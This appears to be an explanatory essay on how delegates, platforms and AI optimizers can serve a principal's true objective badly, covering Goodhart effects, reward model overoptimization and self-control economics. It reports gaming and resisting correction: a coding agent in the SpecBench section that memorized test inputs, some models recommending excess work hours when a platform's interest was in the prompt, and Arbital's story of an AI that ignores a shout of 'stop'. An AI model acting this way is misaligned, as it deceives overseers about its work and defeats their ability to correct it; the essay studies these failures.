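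Even that tiny aspiration caused trouble on the larger grid. The agent passed through so many empty squares that it came to value them very negatively. In a simplified version, where finding food sent the agent back to the start, it began to avoid the food so that it wouldn't be sent back, and lingered in the squares nearby. Adding expectations prevented this, because an empty square is better than the terrible one the agent expects. On the original large grid, adding expectations raised the average reward from 103 to 130. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped.

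With ten nearly equal options, comparison lowered the agent's subjective reward without improving its choices. When payoffs changed constantly, a fixed aspiration of 5 did worse than no aspiration. An aspiration that rose at every step did best, but the agent's subjective reward kept falling even as it collected more of what the designer wanted.

### How far this explains human overconsumption

Dubey and colleagues close with an implication of their results for the consumption of the Earth's resources. If habituation and comparison help agents learn, they reason, these tendencies may be deeply rooted in the human mind, and efforts to reduce overconsumption will have to deal with them. But they warn against generalizing from the simulations to real life.

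The simulations show that a designer can get more of what it wants from an agent whose rewards depend on comparison, even though the agent may receive little subjective reward. Dubey and colleagues assume for illustration that this amounts to unhappiness, and acknowledge that doing so blurs the difference between wanting something and liking it. The designer sets the aspiration, so the agents do not compare themselves with peers.

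Agents in the simulations can't overconsume, because the food never runs out, searching for it carries no penalty, and the designer values the thousandth unit as much as the first. When the aspiration was too high, the agents on the grid collected less food than they could have.

These models don't by themselves imply that humans overconsume; something has to be added. One possibility is that circumstances have changed. Rayo and Becker's account concerns feelings that evolved among hunter-gatherers, for whom more food was usually better, and those feelings could lead to excess where food is cheap and plentiful. Such a mismatch is plausible because the best aspiration level varied widely in the simulations, and a level that suits one environment can be far off in another. But none of the three models includes the change, so they don't show how much of modern consumption it explains. The other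 possibility is to judge consumption by people's own well-being instead of by reproduction or collected food. By that standard, a person who works ever harder for rewards that soon stop pleasing may be consuming and working too much, even though a designer interested only in output would see nothing wrong.

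## The view that the delegator may have no single true objective

Every calculation of agency loss so far began with the principal's utility function. But people often rank the same options differently in the morning and in the evening, or before and after a purchase, and then it is unclear which ranking a delegate should follow. In the earlier example, a financial planner set a 10-hour working day because it gave consumption a weight of 100 where the client gave it 64, and this lowered the client's utility by about 3.7. Suppose now that the client's weight is 100 while shopping and 64 at the end of a working day. The 10-hour day is then two hours too long by the end-of-day weight but optimal by the shopping weight. Judged by the shopping weight, an 8-hour day would lower the client's utility by about 4.3.

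The client may have no single goal, which would be a deeper problem than failing to identify one. One can still claim that the client works too much, but only after deciding whether to judge by what the client wants as a shopper or as a tired worker.

### A planner and a doer in one person

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) treats a single person as an organization with an agency problem. A far-sighted planner cares about lifetime satisfaction, while a separate doer in each period controls spending and cares only about that period. If the first doer is unrestrained and can borrow against future income, it spends a lifetime's income at once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awarded Thaler the Nobel prize in economics, notes that self-control problems stop people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work them out.

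The model accounts for behavior that had puzzled economists, who usually assume that nobody gains from having fewer options. For many years people saved in Christmas clubs, which paid no interest, although an ordinary savings account would have paid some. Shefrin and Thaler think the clubs were popular because they helped people control themselves.

The planner can impose a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or it can make spending less enjoyable, for instance through guilt. Unlike a strict rule, guilt leaves the doer free to respond to circumstances, but it also reduces the pleasure of whatever the doer still buys, which a rule avoids. Shefrin and Thaler compare this with a bank owner who judges loan applicants partly by interview. The owner may tell an equally skilled employee to rely on a scoring formula, because the employee doesn't keep the profits from good judgment and may grow careless.

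Most people give the future some weight, but economists often describe them as having present bias, an extra weight on whatever happens now. Take a student with $9,000 to last from June to August, whose satisfaction in each month is the logarithm of that month's spending. The planner counts the months equally and would spend $3,000 in each, but the student always gives the current month twice the weight of any later one. In June, the current month has half of the total weight, so the student spends half of the money, $4,500. In July, the current month has two thirds of the weight, so the student spends two thirds of the remaining money, $3,000, which leaves $1,500 for August. By the planner's standard, about $8,180 spent evenly would have been just as good, so present bias has cost the student about $820, or 9% of the budget.

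Present bias explains overspending better than overwork. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, find that people who don't foresee their own impatience put off tasks with immediate costs and take immediate rewards too soon. People who do foresee it delay the tasks less but take the rewards even sooner, because they expect to give in tomorrow and so have less reason to wait today. If work is unpleasant and its rewards come later, a person with present bias will tend to do too little of it.

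### What people choose and what they enjoy

What people want (decision utility) can also differ from what they enjoy (experienced utility). Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, point out that people can report an experience moment by moment or in retrospect, and that their retrospective judgments contain systematic errors. For example, a patient might choose to repeat the longer of two painful treatments because it ended gently, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

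Whether the patient is mistaken depends on which kind of utility counts. If it is decision utility, the patient has made no mistake, and a doctor who insists on the shorter treatment overrides the patient's objective. If it is the pain felt at each moment, the patient has chosen badly, and a doctor who obeys carries out the mistake. Perhaps memory should count too, since the patient will live with the memory for much longer than with the pain. Natural selection may have favored wanting things more than we enjoy them, but that does not settle whether a delegate should serve the wanting or the enjoyment.

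Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes a case involving a delegate, based on research by Christopher Hsee, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago. People will pay more for an overfilled cup of ice cream than for an underfilled cup that contains more, but only when they judge the two separately. A parent who sees both at the counter buys the larger serving. The children see only that cup, and would probably have been happier with the other one. The parent is better informed and gets them more ice cream, but chooses wrongly if the standard is the children's enjoyment.

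### Working for more than one can use

Hsee and three colleagues looked for overwork in a setting where it would count as overwork by almost any standard. Bownds (2013) quotes their procedure, which had two five-minute phases. In the first, participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a key to hear an unpleasant noise instead. The noise stood for work, and a set number of noises earned a chocolate. In the second phase, participants could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers home.

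Participants who earned a chocolate for every 20 noises earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3. According to HuffPost, they had predicted that they could eat 3.75. About 60% of their work went into chocolates they left behind. Other participants needed 120 noises for each chocolate and earned 2.5. Both groups listened to the noise for about the same time, which suggests that people worked until they were tired of it, whether or not they had enough chocolates.

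In another experiment the rewards were jokes, and participants had three minutes to get through all the jokes they had earned, so each extra joke left less time for the others. The best number was about 6.6. Participants who went straight to work earned 11.3. Another group, asked beforehand to think about how many jokes they wanted, earned 6.9 and was significantly happier at the end. According to the paper's summary, as quoted by Bownds, denying people excessive earnings can also make them happier.

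These participants earned nearly three times as many chocolates as they expected to eat, more than the few spares that might have been sensible in case they were hungrier than expected. The result is harder to apply outside the laboratory because the researchers deliberately removed savings, heirs and enjoyment of the job, which make it difficult to judge whether a lawyer works too much. Hsee suggests only that the same tendency may exist in real life.

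People may also overwork to seem capable, to others or to themselves. *Hidden Overtime* (Alasalmi, Goldlücke and Jordan, 2023) models a task that skilled workers finish in normal hours and less skilled workers finish only by staying late. The employer sees whether the task is finished but not how long it took, so workers can hide low skill by working overtime and not reporting it. They may also hide it from themselves if they later forget how long the task took.

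Suppose half of all workers are skilled, a spell of overtime costs a worker 10, and a finished task is worth 6 more to the employer than an unfinished one. Each spell of overtime then wastes 4. But if passing for skilled is worth 12 to the workers, the less skilled ones will work overtime anyway. No bonus for finishing can prevent this, though paying workers who fail to finish might reduce it.

The employer bears the loss in this model. Workers foresee the overtime before they know whether they will find the task hard, and they accept the job only for a bonus of 5, which compensates them on average for the overtime. The employer ends up with 2 less than if nobody stayed late. The overtime doesn't improve the workers' image on average either. Once everyone expects it, a finished task is no longer evidence of skill, and the less skilled gain only as much reputation as the skilled lose. If a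 finished task were worth 15 more instead of 6, the workers' vanity would help the employer, who could get worthwhile overtime for less pay.

In surveys that Alasalmi and colleagues cite, 54% of senior auditors and 84% of doctors in training admitted to underreporting their hours. These figures show that people hide work, but not that the hidden work did more harm than good. In the model, asking workers for their hours changes nothing if they can lie freely. A system that makes it difficult to understate hours never lowers welfare and sometimes raises it, and employers have enough reason to install one even if the law doesn't require it.

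### Platforms that learn from clicks

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) provides larger-scale evidence from a randomized experiment designed to estimate how much social media use comes from a lack of self-control. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests habit. Use also fell substantially when people could limit their own future screen time, which someone with perfect self-control would not need to do. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these responses and attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems, implying that people use it about 45% more than they would without those problems.

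*Hooked on your smartphone?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate. The 31% figure is measured against people's long-run preferences. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott and colleagues urge policymakers to consider measures that help users act on those preferences.

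To do this, a platform would first have to learn its users' long-run preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants to please its users but infers their wishes from their behavior. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips and refills it, while the guest hopes the host will move it elsewhere.

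Their user has an impulsive self, called system 1, and a reflective self, called system 2. After each post or video there is a probability p that system 1 wants another, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one. Every item also takes up time worth W. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items in a session is

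1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected value of the session to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items the user sees after having had enough, which take time and give system 2 no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. The table shows its effect when v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants 5 items on average.

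| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that adjusts moreishness to maximize session length will settle on sessions of 15 items, three times what the user wanted, where the user gains nothing from visiting. If it makes them slightly longer, the user quits altogether. Until then, the platform can't tell from session length that the user is losing value. For example, if better content raised q to 0.9 with no moreishness, sessions would last 10 items and be worth 20. If p rose to 5/6 instead, with q still at 0.8, sessions would also last 10 items but be worth only 5.

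Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a reasonable guide when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Otherwise, a platform needs other evidence, such as surveys of how much time people had wanted to spend. Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2.

The platform in this model has good intentions and accurate records, but it would err even if it sold no advertising, because it treats system 1's behavior as evidence of what system 2 wants. But Kleinberg and colleagues chose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, and they acknowledge that one could instead describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. The results depend heavily on this choice. If each item seen on impulse counted as enjoyment worth 0.5, the session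 of 14 items would be worth 5.5 instead of 1. If each counted as 1, moreishness would do no harm.

### Income that no longer reveals welfare

Governments face a similar problem when they judge people's welfare by what they earn. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) consider AI agents that choose or recommend working hours using a rule the government can't see. They call the resulting income welfare-opaque because the same earnings and the same response to a tax can go with different effects on welfare.

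Three clients like the one at the start might have true weights on consumption of 64, 100 and 144. Choosing for themselves, they would work 8, 10 and 12 hours a day, but an agent has each of them work 10. If a tax leads the agent to cut everyone's day to 9 hours, the first client is better off by about 2.8 and the others are worse off by 1.0 and 5.7, leaving aside the tax payment itself. The tax office sees three identical incomes fall by the same amount. If the clients had chosen their own hours, the office could have assumed that each was near their best choice, where the square rule implies that a small change does little harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a higher tax rate does extra good where agents make people work too much and extra harm where they make people work too little. Spending through an agent may be just as uninformative, for example if the agent picks more expensive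 products for richer users regardless of their tastes.

Zhang and colleagues also had five AI models choose weekly hours for invented workers. Each of the 27 options came with the worker's after-tax income, unmet needs and fatigue, and a score combining the three. When told to act as faithful assistants, the models chose the highest-scoring option in all 450 runs. In other runs, the prompt also included a platform's interest in getting more work done.

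| Model (720 runs each) | Runs with too many hours | Runs with too few hours | Average error in weekly hours | Average score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | +0.03 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | −0.07 | 1.66 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | −0.70 | 16.02 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | +1.54 | 16.16 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | +0.15 | 15.43 |

Qwen's average error was close to zero because its overly long and overly short weeks canceled out, but it still lost almost as much of the score as GPT-mini did. These recommendations were for imaginary people, so they show that models can differ in this way, but not how common such differences are in real employment.

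The models' faithfulness also depended on seeing the scores. In a follow-up, they put the best option first in all 89 valid replies when they saw the scores, in 26 of 90 when they got the formula for the score, and in 3 of 89 when they saw only quantities such as income and fatigue. Claude ranked the options correctly in all 18 of its replies with the formula, so the other models probably had trouble with the calculation. Without the formula, the models had no way to know which ranking the researchers had in mind, because nobody had told them how to weigh income against fatigue.

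Real users have no ready-made welfare score. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless assume that each worker has fixed true preferences, which surveys and audits of the agent could help to reveal. But if someone weighs income and fatigue differently at different times, even a complete record of the agent's decisions would not settle how the agent affected their welfare.

### Limits that people accept in advance

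People do not usually treat all their preferences as equally authoritative. Shefrin and Thaler mention gamblers who bring only as much cash as they are willing to lose and tell their friends not to lend them more, whatever they say later. They also describe a diner who always orders too much when hungry and surrounded by the smell of food, but who would order the right amount by telephone at three in the afternoon. The diner knows about this bias and would welcome help overcoming it, so a delegate that ordered less would be following the diner's own standard.

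Some choices are also mistakes by all of a person's standards. The student who spent $4,500 in June, $3,000 in July and $1,500 in August could have moved $50 from June and $50 from July to August. Even with present bias, the student would prefer the new plan in all three months. Without a commitment, however, the student would spend part of the money meant for August in July. A delegate could hold the student to the plan, or stop someone from earning chocolates nobody would eat, without deciding which of the person's preferences were the true ones.

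Such unanimity cannot settle every choice between plans. The student could spend $3,000 every month, or $4,500 in June and $2,250 in each of the other two months. Neither plan can be improved from the standpoint of all three months. The student prefers the second plan in June and the first in July and August. Anyone who calls the even split the student's true objective is taking the planner's side.

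Shefrin and Thaler illustrate this difficulty with someone who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner, but at dinner time always wants meat. Buying fish in the afternoon is rational only if the earlier preference is in some sense right, and the example gives no reason to think it is. A rule adopted in advance to guard against impulses can also be a mistake, because it can cost people money when their impulses pose no danger. Many students turned down subsidized loans at 3% interest, though they could have put the money in a savings account at a sure profit. Shefrin and Thaler's best explanation is that the students were averse to borrowing as such.

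Letting people choose their own limits does not always reveal what they want, either. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, discuss a woman called Norma who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty about leaving the friend with nothing, so she splits it equally, although she would much rather have somebody else give her all of it. She would also refuse to hand the decision to a person who would do so, because she would still feel responsible, so none of her choices reveals her preference.

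Bernheim and colleagues tested for such effects in an online experiment, using the feelings that participants expected each outcome to produce. They estimated that people were better off when a computer picked a division of money than when they picked the same division themselves, especially when the division was unequal. A delegate that copies someone's choices could therefore serve that person worse than one that departs from them.

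With self-control, taking the decision away may do the opposite. In their surveys, people expected to benefit more from measures such as higher penalties for early withdrawals from retirement savings if participation was voluntary than if it was mandatory. So although many users limit their own screen time, this is weak evidence that they would benefit if a platform imposed the same limits.

Self-reported happiness doesn't provide a neutral standard either. In the experiment, other feelings helped predict what people chose even after Bernheim and colleagues had accounted for happiness and satisfaction. They propose inferring from people's choices how much each feeling matters to them, then comparing outcomes by the feelings they produce, regardless of who made the choice. This method would reveal what Norma wants, but it helps less with the student, whose choices in June imply a different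 weight for August than those in July.

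## Does the loss stay bounded as the delegate becomes more capable?

Any objective that differs from the principal's can lead an agent to a choice that isn't the best one for the principal. There is a Goodhart effect only if, past some point, the principal would have been better off with an agent that pursued its objective less successfully. A wrong objective doesn't always produce this effect, and the principal has reason to fear a more capable agent only when it does.

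The earlier agent maximizes 20x − x²/2 and buys 20 units of advertising, the last ten of which reduce the principal's utility from 50 to 0. If each unit were worth 30 to the principal instead of 10, true utility would be 30x − x²/2. The principal would get 450 from the best quantity, 30 units, and 400 from the agent's 20, so the loss would again be 50. But every unit the agent bought would make the principal better off, and by more than it raised the agent's own score. AI safety researchers call this reverse Goodhart.

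Replacing the true utility with twice the proxy minus the true utility turns an ordinary Goodhart effect into such a case. Here, 2(20x − x²/2) − (10x − x²/2) gives 30x − x²/2. Anyone who expects a Goodhart effect therefore needs a specific belief about the principal and the proxy, for example that options with extreme scores usually come at the expense of something the principal values.

One general argument favors pessimism. A proxy and the true value may move together in ordinary circumstances, but there has to be some reason for them to keep doing so in the extraordinary circumstances that a powerful optimizer seeks out. Without one, the true value should drift back toward its average as the proxy climbs. The agent would then be useless, but not necessarily ruinous.

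### A shopper with the wrong weights

Suppose that a household sends an agent to market with a fixed budget. The household values x₁ units of one good and x₂ units of another at

u = 3 ln(x₁) + 6 ln(x₂).

An extra dollar spent on a good adds utility equal to the good's weight divided by the amount already spent on it. The best plan makes this equal for both goods, so the household should spend in proportion to the weights, a third on the first good and two thirds on the second. The agent thinks the weights are 0.2 and 1.2, so it spends 86% on the second good instead of 67%, and the household loses about 1.03 units of utility.

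If p₁ and p₂ are the best shares and q₁ and q₂ are the agent's, the loss equals the sum of the true weights, here 9, multiplied by

D(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is zero when they match, and it grows without limit as the agent's share for a good the household wants approaches zero. Here it is about 0.115.

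The loss in utility doesn't depend on the size of the budget. It is as bad as losing 11% of the money and spending the rest perfectly. The table shows how the loss changes as the agent comes closer to ignoring the first good.

| Agent's weight on the first good (its weight on the second is 1.2) | Share spent on the first good | Utility lost | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct ratio) | 33% | 0 | 0% |
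| 0.2 | 14% | 1.03 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 1.6% | 6.7 | 53% |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 13.5 | 78% |
| 0 | 0% | unlimited | 100% |

The loss is unlimited in utility, because this household can't do without either good, but in money it never exceeds the budget.

As the agent moves from 67% to 86%, its own score rises and the household's utility falls, which is a Goodhart effect. A household that doesn't know which good the agent overrates can't tell it to stop at 67%, so it has to decide whether following the agent all the way is best on average. In simulations of this model, agents ranked 1,000 ways of dividing a budget by estimated utility. When a typical error multiplied or divided a good's value by about 2.7, the top-ranked division was the best choice on average. When the typical factor was about 20, true utility rose until about the 95th percentile of the ranking and then fell sharply, so households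 would have done better with the division at that point than with the agent's top choice. The effect was stronger with fewer goods and with goods of more similar value.

These agents took their estimates at face value. An agent that knew how large its errors tended to be could avoid the effect by discounting its extreme estimates, but it would be at risk again if it misjudged the size of its errors.

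### Why a wider search finds larger errors

An agent that compares many options tends to pick one it has overestimated. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* starts from the winner's curse in auctions. If an item is worth $10 to every bidder and their estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has probably still bid too much. The optimizer's curse is the same problem for a single agent choosing among its own options.

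In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. If the errors follow bell curves, the agent will choose one of the bad actions about 90% of the time and average about −$17. Choosing at random would average −$5. With only one action of each kind, the agent would average about −$1.50, so it does worse when it considers more options.

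Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, used the name Goodhart's curse for cases where the errors are in the stated objective itself. An agent that maximizes a flawed statement of human values will tend to find outcomes that the statement overrates. A more powerful agent searches more possibilities and can exploit smaller flaws.

Greater capability can also remove the uncertainty that kept a system cautious. Suppose designers choose the wrong target for an AI system, such as whatever human brains value, and tell it to treat its objective as an uncertain estimate of that target. While the system knows little about brains, it has reason to listen when people object. In Arbital's story, it later scans a brain in detail, concludes that brains want heroin most of all, and no longer treats a shout of "stop" as evidence about its target.

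Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly worked out when the curse applies. It credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample, the bell-curve case of the basketball players, in which a higher score is still better on average. The agent with ten actions did badly because its estimates were far less accurate for the bad actions. If the errors in all ten estimates had been drawn from the same bell curve, the action with the highest estimate would still have been the best choice on average.

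### Rare but enormous errors

How often extreme errors occur can matter more than how large errors usually are. Suppose the quality of an agent's options follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent scores them perfectly, except that one option in 10,000 has a fault that inflates its score. In one version, every fault adds exactly 100 points. In another, faults add at least 100 points but vary so widely that the largest is far larger than the rest. The table gives the average quality of the highest-scoring option.

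| Options searched | No faults | Every fault adds 100 | Faults vary enormously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 100 million | 5.7 | 3.9 | 0 |

An agent that searches 10,000 options will probably find a faulty one and choose it. A million options include about 100 faulty ones. If their scores are equally inflated, the agent picks the best of them, and quality recovers as the search widens. If some scores are inflated far more than others, the agent picks the option with the most inflated score, whose quality is only average. Someone who watched the agents search 100 options could hardly tell these situations apart.

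A quantity has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as with personal wealth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyzes a proxy that equals the goal plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves, selecting for a higher proxy keeps raising the goal, although the proxy becomes less and less useful for telling which of the very top options is better. If the goal has a maximum and the error has an exponential tail, which is thicker than a bell curve's but not heavy, the goal rises to a plateau. If the error instead has a power-law tail, which is heavier still, the goal first rises and then falls back to its average without selection. When the goal and the error both have power-law tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier. Hard optimization can be safe if the goal's tail is heavier, because an extreme score then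 usually reflects an extremely good option.

When the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, even mild selection on the proxy can cause problems. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the paper's rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than about the top half. Under the same rule, selecting the top 14% requires a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995.

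Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model while penalizing changes from its original behavior, measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty may fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model behaves as before, except that one answer in a million now earns a mistaken score of 10 million. The average score rises by 10, but the answers are no better on average. The penalty is tiny because, with heavy tails, the original model already gave such answers occasionally. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

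Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. The scores of ordinary generated text roughly followed a bell curve, and an automated search for unusually high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to produce the failure. This is modest evidence for light tails, because the models were small and the test measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that real errors aren't independent of quality.

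### When bad options have the largest errors

Independence is a strong assumption. An honest fund manager reports roughly accurate returns, but a fraudulent one can report any figure. An investor who picks the fund with the highest reported return among thousands may well pick a fraud, even if reported and actual returns agree closely for most funds.

If errors are independent of the goal, heavy-tailed errors can at worst cancel the benefit of selection. If they are not independent, *On Goodhart's law* proves that the loss can be unlimited. In its example, worse options have heavier-tailed errors, and the average true value of the top-scoring options falls toward minus infinity as selection gets stronger. This happens even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

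Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases of dependence. In one, the goal and the error jointly follow a bell curve. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average goal is then about

(a + c)m / (a + b + 2c).

The expected value of the goal keeps rising with m as long as the goal varies more than the error, so dependence between the two does no harm by itself here. If the error varies more, the expected value can fall as m rises. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, raising m by 1 lowers it by 0.25. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so a principal who checked it on ordinary cases would reject it.

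In the other case, the goal's value can't fall below zero, and the least valuable options have the largest errors. Selecting for a higher proxy score then pushes the goal's average value toward zero, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Doubling the required score cuts the average to a quarter for one choice of tail and to a sixteenth for a lighter one. This happens because a huge score is stronger evidence of a bad option when huge errors are rarer.

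Feedback between an agent and its surroundings may create such errors. *On Goodhart's law* simulates a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what the user asks for. The designers know the user's real taste but underestimate how quickly the user becomes addicted. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure gave a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it shows that a good overall correlation is weak evidence that the top-scoring option is a good one.

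*Take Goodhart Seriously* bases its call for a limit on optimization partly on the tail theorems. It argues that the favorable cases need narrow conditions that nobody has shown to hold for general-purpose AI, so optimization that works against the developer's aims is plausibly the default. The cases are hard to tell apart in advance, as the search of 100 options illustrates. But not knowing which theorem applies isn't evidence for the worst one, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are mild evidence for light tails.

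### Catastrophe under a fixed objective

A different argument concerns how much a designer would have to tell an agent to make it safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe under almost any consequentialist objective that its designer fixes in advance. A consequentialist objective scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about, so an objective that rewards an AI system for copying human actions would not count.

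They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between what two agents would achieve. The first agent knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second understands the world perfectly but maximizes a random objective unrelated to what the designer wants, and it might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize.

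Their main theorem gives the least information about the true objective that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the fraction of outcomes that are safe, and let a be the probability that any given outcome turns out to be attainable. If the agent is to reach a safe outcome at least half of the time, the proxy must contain at least

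(1/a) × D bits,

where D is the KL divergence, in bits, of a fair coin from a coin that lands heads with probability s. The factor 1/a appears because the outcome that the proxy ranks highest will usually be impossible. The proxy must therefore identify a long list of safe alternatives, about 1/a of them, so that at least one is likely to be available.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would fit on a CD. For a coding agent that manages an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and picking out some safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one completely. For each item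 on the list to require a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 10 trillion. The theorem proves that the requirement grows as safe or attainable outcomes become rarer, but not that it is out of reach.

The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and they argue that the requirement remains enormous if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They still assume that each group is equally likely to be good and that knowing which outcomes are attainable doesn't help to tell which are good. But people know that a world much like the present one is tolerable, and such a world is nearly always attainable. If one group were almost certain to be attainable, the formula would require only a few bits.

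Marklund and colleagues pair this theorem with another that they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from the best things it could do in complete ignorance and shifts only somewhat toward what the proxy favors, instead of maximizing it. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some degree of optimization will do better than ignorance. The only condition is that some of the choices that look equally good to the ignorant agent will sometimes turn out better than others. Limited capability can therefore beat both inaction and full capability, at least when full capability would be catastrophic. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but it doesn't cover every proxy or show how to find the right degree of optimization.

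True utility in this model always lies between −1 and 1, so the loss is bounded by assumption, though it can still be catastrophic. The theorem also applies only to an objective that stays fixed while the agent learns about the world.

### What experiments have found

Experimenters can't ask people to judge millions of answers, so they often use a large "gold" reward model instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the classic experiments of this kind, on models from the GPT-3 series that are now far out of date. The experimenters trained smaller proxy models to predict which answers the gold model would score higher, then optimized a language model against a proxy. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

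In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. That can take a very long search. If the peak comes at about 400 answers, the gold score gets back to its starting level only at about 1.3 billion. The experimenters chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Both formulas imply an unlimited loss at greater distances, but that is an extrapolation.

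Optimizing the proxy did no more harm with a more capable language model. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The paper tested only these two sizes and warns that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

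A newer study measures how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched up to 8,192 answers per question. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

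√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, 500 times as much data would raise its ceiling by only about 40%. The fit was very good, although for the smallest proxy log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. Optimizing far beyond what the data support brings no further benefit and risks making things worse.

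In the theory behind this formula, hard optimization is harmless if the proxy gives each answer the average true value that the data imply, because a higher expected proxy score then always means a higher expected true value. The agent may still fall short of the best, but optimizing less hard never improves its results on average. The peaks and declines in the experiments therefore suggest that real reward models are too confident about unusual answers. The feedback they learn from affects this. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from an expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and one that also learned from the expert's written comments held up better.

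*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, but it never disappeared. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Letting the agents search longer did not reliably close the gap.

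Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between the visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but a weak model may fail the hidden tests because the task is too hard for it. The gap also shows only that the visible score overstates the quality of the program. If the hidden score fell as the agent improved its visible score, that would be a Goodhart effect.

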